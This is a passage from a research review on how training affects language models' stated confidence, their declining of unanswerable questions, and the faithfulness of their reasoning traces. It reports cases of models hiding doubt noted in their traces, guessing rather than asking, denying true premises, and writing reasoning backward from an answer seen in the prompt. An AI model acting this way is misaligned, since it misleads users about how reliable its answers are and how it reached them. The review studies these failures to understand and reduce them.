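Xi and colleagues found that the student's success rate was a worse training target than the probe's score, even though it was closer to the model's true accuracy on the training questions. A student trained on success rates had an ECE of 0.227 on unfamiliar questions, twice Probe-SD's. On MMLU its ECE was 0.109, compared with 0.085 for the untrained model and 0.023 for Probe-SD. The researchers suggest that a student can learn to report the part of a success rate that its own hidden state encodes, but can only memorise the rest question by question. Their experiment with mixed labels supports this. Labels that combined the ranking of the probe's scores with the values of the success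 rates produced about 70% of the improvement on unfamiliar questions, and the reverse mixture produced none. This result may not apply to CaOPD, which recalculates its success rates throughout training, and neither group tested its method against the other's.

Reports of how RLCR affects accuracy also conflict. In Zhang and colleagues' chemistry test, it reached 65.8%, compared with 74.5% for ordinary reinforcement learning. Damani and colleagues found a loss of only one point, and Wang and colleagues found a gain of one point on mathematics.

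### Can confidence be trained apart from the trace?

If these remedies work, a developer might train on cleaned traces and repair the stated confidence separately. Xi and colleagues' control is the best test of whether stated confidence can change without affecting accuracy. They trained a student on the model's own traces and left the confidence unchanged. Its ECE on unfamiliar questions was 0.522, compared with 0.113 after relabelling, and its accuracy was the same to within a percentage point. Relabelling can evidently change stated confidence a great deal without making the answers less accurate. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the new numbers, because the judge model selected traces whose wording matched them.

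An example from Zhang and colleagues shows that two models can give the same reasoning but state very different confidence. Asked to fetch a Bible verse with a software tool, the SDFT and CaOPD models both added settings that the reference answer did not include. Their published reasoning is the same sentence, word for word, but the SDFT model reported a confidence of 1.00 and the CaOPD model reported 0.10.

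CaOPD also comes closest to testing the developer's plan, since its students still learn their reasoning from a teacher that is shown the answer. With SDPO on chemistry, Qwen3-8B reached a strict ranking score of 0.669, compared with 0.546 for RLCR, which has no such teacher. So a student of an answer-shown teacher can learn to state useful confidence. But these models wrote short traces that contained little doubt to begin with, and they were trained on the same kind of question they were tested on. None of the studies calibrated both a model trained on full traces and one trained on cleaned traces, which would show whether removing the search limits how good stated confidence can get. Yoon and colleagues' editing test suggests that it might, since removing the search from a trace worsened both ECE and AUROC.

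Training the final number separately can also leave it far from the confidence stated in the trace. Xi and colleagues tested ConfTuner, an earlier method that trains only the final number. It ranked answers on unfamiliar questions better than Probe-SD did (an AUROC of 0.815 against 0.783). But about 22% of its responses also stated a confidence within the trace, and in 28% of those, the two numbers differed by more than 20 points. Among responses that stated both, gaps that large occurred in 0.5% for the original model and 0.1% for Probe-SD.

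Calibrated confidence scores also miss errors that a model makes consistently. The probe mostly separates questions the model can answer from those it can't, and is much worse at telling which of several answers to the same question is right. When Qwen3-14B gave the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question however the researchers ordered the options, every source of confidence they tested stayed high, averaging between 0.65 and 0.89, with the probe at 0.67.

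## Whether the model admits what it does not know

A calibrated confidence score helps only if the user asks for it and the question has an answer. Suppose someone asks how many whole numbers are divisible by 2 or 5 but forgets to give an upper limit. A model might write in its trace, "There's no upper limit, so I'll assume 100," and then answer "60". The trace accurately shows how the model got its answer, but the answer leaves out the assumption. The model should have asked for the limit.

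An honest model should state in its answer any serious doubt that arose in its reasoning, decline or ask for clarification when nobody could answer the question as it stands, and show in its trace how it reached its answer. The model that assumed 100 did only the last of these. Now suppose the limit is 100, but a model finds the answer 60 in its prompt and writes "50 + 20 − 10 = 60". It has no doubt to state and no reason to decline, but its trace presents a calculation that justifies the answer as if the model had used it to find the answer.

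### Reasoning models decline less often

A model's low confidence in its answer is not a reliable sign that the question is unanswerable. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) reports that, in five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, recognising unanswerable questions takes a different signal from recognising wrong answers. Fixing a model's stated confidence may therefore not be enough to make it recognise unanswerable questions.

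The broadest test of declining to answer is *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which gave 20 models more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some questions rest on a false premise, and others ask about things nobody knows. Many leave out a necessary fact, such as the dog's weight in a question about a drug dosed at 5 mg per kilogram. A judge model decided whether each response was an abstention, counting requests for clarification and stated caveats as abstentions. It was right 88% of the time on a hand-labelled sample.

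The first two pairs in the table each consist of an ordinary model and a version of it fine-tuned for reasoning. The last pair, from OpenAI, is a looser comparison.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Unanswerable questions declined (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 78 | 66 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 81 | 46 |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | 75 | 71 |
| s1.1 32B | 80 | 43 |
| GPT-4o | 75 | 69 |
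| o1 | 80 | 66 |

The two fine-tuned models were slightly more accurate but declined to answer 20 and 28 points less often. The test itself may explain part of that gap, because the researchers stopped the reasoning after 4,000 tokens and, for s1.1, added the words "Final Answer:", which encourage a definite answer. But even with that cue always present, letting s1.1 reason longer made it more accurate without making it decline more often, and on one set of mathematics problems it declined less often.

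Zeng and colleagues found a larger drop on two sets of factual questions. Qwen2.5-32B left 2,492 questions unanswered, while the version distilled from DeepSeek-R1 left 76. The distilled model got only 3.7% of the additional questions it answered right. Its expected calibration error on them was 0.717, so if it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 75%. It was trained from the base model rather than the chat model, but two others trained from chat models also left very few questions unanswered. Zeng and colleagues mention an exception from an earlier comparison, in which o1 left more factual questions unanswered than GPT-4o.

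DeepSeek-AI filtered the traces used to train these distilled models by answer, but the traces still contained plenty of doubt. Keeping doubt in the traces evidently doesn't ensure that a model will decline to answer.

Newer open models show a similar pattern. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning and ordinary versions of models from six families, including Qwen3 and Olmo 3.1. Every model's prompt warned that information might be missing. The reasoning versions were better at answering than at abstaining, while the ordinary versions were better at abstaining. Some of this difference may reflect the reasoning models' better answers. None of these comparisons includes the strongest commercial models of late 2026.

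These studies all compare finished models, which differ in much more than their traces. Kirichenko and colleagues came closer to isolating a cause by testing the Tülu 3 models after each stage of training. After reinforcement learning from checked answers, the smaller model declined to answer 51% of unanswerable questions, down from 53%, and the larger one declined 66%, down from 67%. These drops are much smaller than the gaps between finished models, so this kind of reinforcement learning alone may not explain those gaps.

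Even a response that counts as declining may not be honest. *DeclineCraft* (2026) drew its unanswerable questions from pages published after the models' training data ended. Without access to documents, models denied the question's premise in 32.4% of responses, and 9 of 14 model families did so more often than they abstained. These denials count as declining to answer, but they are probably false.

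### Why solved problems teach guessing

A training set made only of solved problems contains no examples of a model rightly declining to answer. Rejection sampling discards every trace that ends in "I don't know" because that never matches the known answer, and it excludes unanswerable problems because they have no known answer to compare with. The remaining traces may express doubt along the way, but they all end in a definite answer.

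Reinforcement learning has the same gap. If a right answer receives a reward of 1 and everything else receives 0, a guess with a 1% chance of being right receives 0.01 on average, while abstaining receives 0.

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models with reinforcement learning on about 40,000 competition problems. In one version of the training set, they replaced 10% of the problems with unanswerable variants and rewarded the model for replying "I don't know" to those. They instructed the model in every prompt to give that reply if it didn't know the answer.

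In the original version of one problem, someone erases a number from a list of consecutive whole numbers starting with 1. The remaining numbers average 35 7/17, and the task is to find the erased number, which is 7. The unanswerable variant omits "starting with 1". The model trained only on solvable problems assumed that the list had 18 numbers and answered 37, which fits the remaining facts, but so does 7. The model trained on the mixed set wrote that the first number and the length of the list were unknown, and answered "I don't know".

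Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems. After training on solvable problems alone, it declined 8%. The table compares the two training sets, with all figures in percent.

| Model | Declined, solvable only | Declined, 10% unanswerable | AMC 2023 accuracy, solvable only | AMC 2023 accuracy, 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 81 | 55 | 47 |
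| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8 | 85 | 57 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 | 4 | 57 | 47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 | 79 | 15 | 12 |

The effect is very large in three of the four models, and the smallest model needed a mixture with 30% unanswerable problems. Accuracy fell most on AMC 2023. On the other four mathematics tests, no model lost more than 5 points.

The result is less certain outside mathematics. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct went from declining 9% of a set of unanswerable factual questions to 99%, which Shi and colleagues take as a sign that it had learned the limits of its knowledge. But all their answerable tests were mathematical, so the model might also have declined factual questions it could answer. About 13% of the "unanswerable" variants failed a manual check, so some of the training probably rewarded declining solvable problems.

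A developer can also reward abstention on problems that have answers but are too hard for the model. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and abstaining c, then abstaining beats guessing whenever the chance of success is below c. However, when Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) used this reward with c = 0.4 in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, a small Qwen3 model ended up abstaining on every training problem. Once a model almost always abstains, it rarely produces the correct answers that would train it to attempt problems, so the training signal fades.

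Their alternative is to maximise

(1 − c) · log p(success) + c · log(1 − p(error))

The first term falls steeply as success becomes rare, so the model keeps a strong incentive to solve problems. Suppose each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p. If p is at least c, the expression is highest when the model always attempts the problem. Otherwise, it is highest when the model attempts the problem with probability (1 − c) / (1 − p). With c = 0.8 and p = 0.1, the model should attempt the problem 22% of the time.

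Arora and colleagues trained one model at five values of c, each with its own instruction about caution. On AIME problems, the model gave wrong answers 79.1% of the time when told always to attempt an answer, and 8.9% of the time under the most cautious instruction. Its success rate fell by only 3.1 points, so it must have abstained at least 73% of the time under the cautious instruction. The model learned to abstain through changes to its rewards and instructions, without any example traces to copy.

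None of these experiments compared cleaned traces with full ones on the same problems. They show that how readily a model declines to answer depends on which problems and outcomes training rewards. I infer that filtering SFT traces by answer has the same effect, based on what the filter removes, and I think the inference is strong.

### Doubt in the trace, certainty in the answer

A model that fails to decline may still have noticed the problem. In one trace from Arora and colleagues' ordinary reinforcement learning, the model doubts several approaches and then writes, "Given the time constraints, I'll guess 1." The user who sees only the 1 learns nothing of this. (The stated reason is also a poor account of what happened, since a language model has no clock.)

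Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, used 404 unanswerable questions to measure how often a model answers anyway after its trace has identified the problem. A judge first read only the question and the trace, and checked whether the trace explicitly identified missing or inconsistent information. Qwen3-4B's traces did so for nearly four fifths of the questions, but in 42.7% of those cases the model still gave an unsupported answer. That is about a third of all the questions, and more than half of those the model failed to decline. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models internally register whether a problem is solvable but don't abstain when it isn't.

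Li and Gu then trained the model by on-policy self-distillation, with a frozen copy of itself as the teacher. The teacher's prompt instructed it to answer if the question was answerable and to abstain otherwise, and did not include a solution. The student trained for ten steps on a single problem about the cost of a payphone call, with the rate for the first minutes left out. For comparison, they trained other copies on one solvable problem each, including the same payphone problem with the rate restored.

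| Training problem | Unanswerable questions declined (%) | Answerable questions right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0 | 90.6 |
| Payphone, rate missing | 86.1 | 87.1 |
| Payphone, rate restored | 45.8 | 90.3 |
| Solvable school problem | 60.9 | 90.3 |
| Solvable competition problem | 50.0 | 91.8 |

After this training, the model ignored a problem identified in its own trace in 4.5% of cases, down from 42.7%. Its ability to detect missing information probably did not improve, because a probe of its activations separated answerable from unanswerable questions about equally well before training (AUROC 0.957) and after (0.955). As in Ye and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, the signal was present before the model learned to act on it.

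The two payphone runs directly compare training data that differ by one sentence. But Li and Gu go too far in saying that missing information alone drives the effect, because one of the solvable problems also raised the rate by 14 points. The payphone problem was also a favourable choice, since it did better than the six other unanswerable problems in their main comparison, two of which had almost no effect.

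The same general method, self-distillation, suppressed useful doubt in Kim and colleagues' mathematics experiments, where the teacher saw a solution. But a teacher instructed to abstain when necessary trained the student to act on its doubt. Whether self-distillation threatens honesty therefore depends on what the teacher's prompt contains.

Longer reasoning isn't necessarily more honest either. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that models usually identified missing information within the first quarter of the trace and then kept going. When they trained several models with a reward that penalised reasoning beyond that point, the traces became 44% shorter on average and abstention improved by 14.7%. Some of the improvement may have come from practice at abstaining, because the reward also depended on the outcome and about 60% of the training problems were unanswerable. Still, much of what the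 models wrote after finding the gap apparently didn't help the user, and cutting it need not remove the warning that information is missing.

If cleaning removes warnings such as "the initial rate is missing" from the training traces, a model might stop writing them. Its traces would then no longer contradict its confident answers. This could improve the model's result on Li and Gu's measure, which counts only traces that identify a problem, but users would be no better informed. It is not known whether training on cleaned traces has this effect, since Li and Gu did not compare students trained on cleaned traces with students trained on full ones.

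Final answers already convey little doubt. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge. When models attempted a question that lacked necessary context, they stated an assumption or mentioned the gap before answering in only 27 of 471 cases. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% versus 40.2%), but hedging separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.56, so a user could not rely on an unhedged answer being right.

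### Reasoning written from a known answer

When a model sees the answer first, it can choose steps because they lead to that answer. It writes "50 + 20 − 10 = 60" when the prompt contains 60, but might write "50 + 20 = 70" just as fluently if the prompt contained 70. STaR's hinted traces have this problem, and its answer filter can't remove it because the hint supplies the answer that the filter checks. The steps may be valid, but they don't show whether or how the model could have found the answer without the hint.

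A student trained on such traces doesn't necessarily inherit the fault. The student isn't shown the answer, so it may have to use its steps to find one, and even a very tidy trace could then accurately describe how it did so. Or it may settle on an answer early and write steps to fit. Researchers could test this by changing a step partway through the student's trace and checking whether the answer changes too. The results for teachers that were shown the answer don't establish that their students' traces became less accurate accounts of how the students reached their answers.

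*Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) gives more direct evidence that a trace can be a poor explanation of a right answer. The researchers used fixed rules to break questions into smaller steps, so that they could check every step in a trace. They trained models on either correct or incorrect traces, always paired with the right final answer. Incorrect traces did not necessarily lower accuracy, and correct traces led to correct answers on only 28% of the test problems. This doesn't prove that the models ignored their traces, because a model can use a faulty step and still reach the right answer.

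Bhambri and colleagues also asked 100 people to rate several kinds of trace. Training on DeepSeek-R1's long traces produced the most accurate models, but readers found those traces the hardest to interpret, rating them on average 3.39 out of 5 for interpretability and 4.59 for mental effort. The researchers recommend separating training text from the text shown to users. That seems sensible, and it removes one reason to clean the training data. But a summary written for users afterwards is also a justification of the answer, and it can mislead them if it leaves out a doubt that should have affected that answer.

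Putting more hesitation into traces would not solve the problem. When Kirichenko and colleagues had their judge read the traces as well as the answers, it found more justified abstentions but also more unjustified ones, especially for models like s1.1, which its developers had encouraged to write "Wait". A reader who took every sign of hesitation as a warning would reject many sound answers.

Hesitation can also make an answer seem better considered than it is. Gani and colleagues note that users often take long traces as signs of deliberation and competence, although other research has found that traces are often only weakly connected to how the model produces the answer. In the divisibility problem, "Wait, maybe that counts some numbers twice" is useful to a reader if the model had been about to answer 70, but if a developer inserted it into a solution that was never in doubt, it is as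 misleading as deleting a real hesitation.
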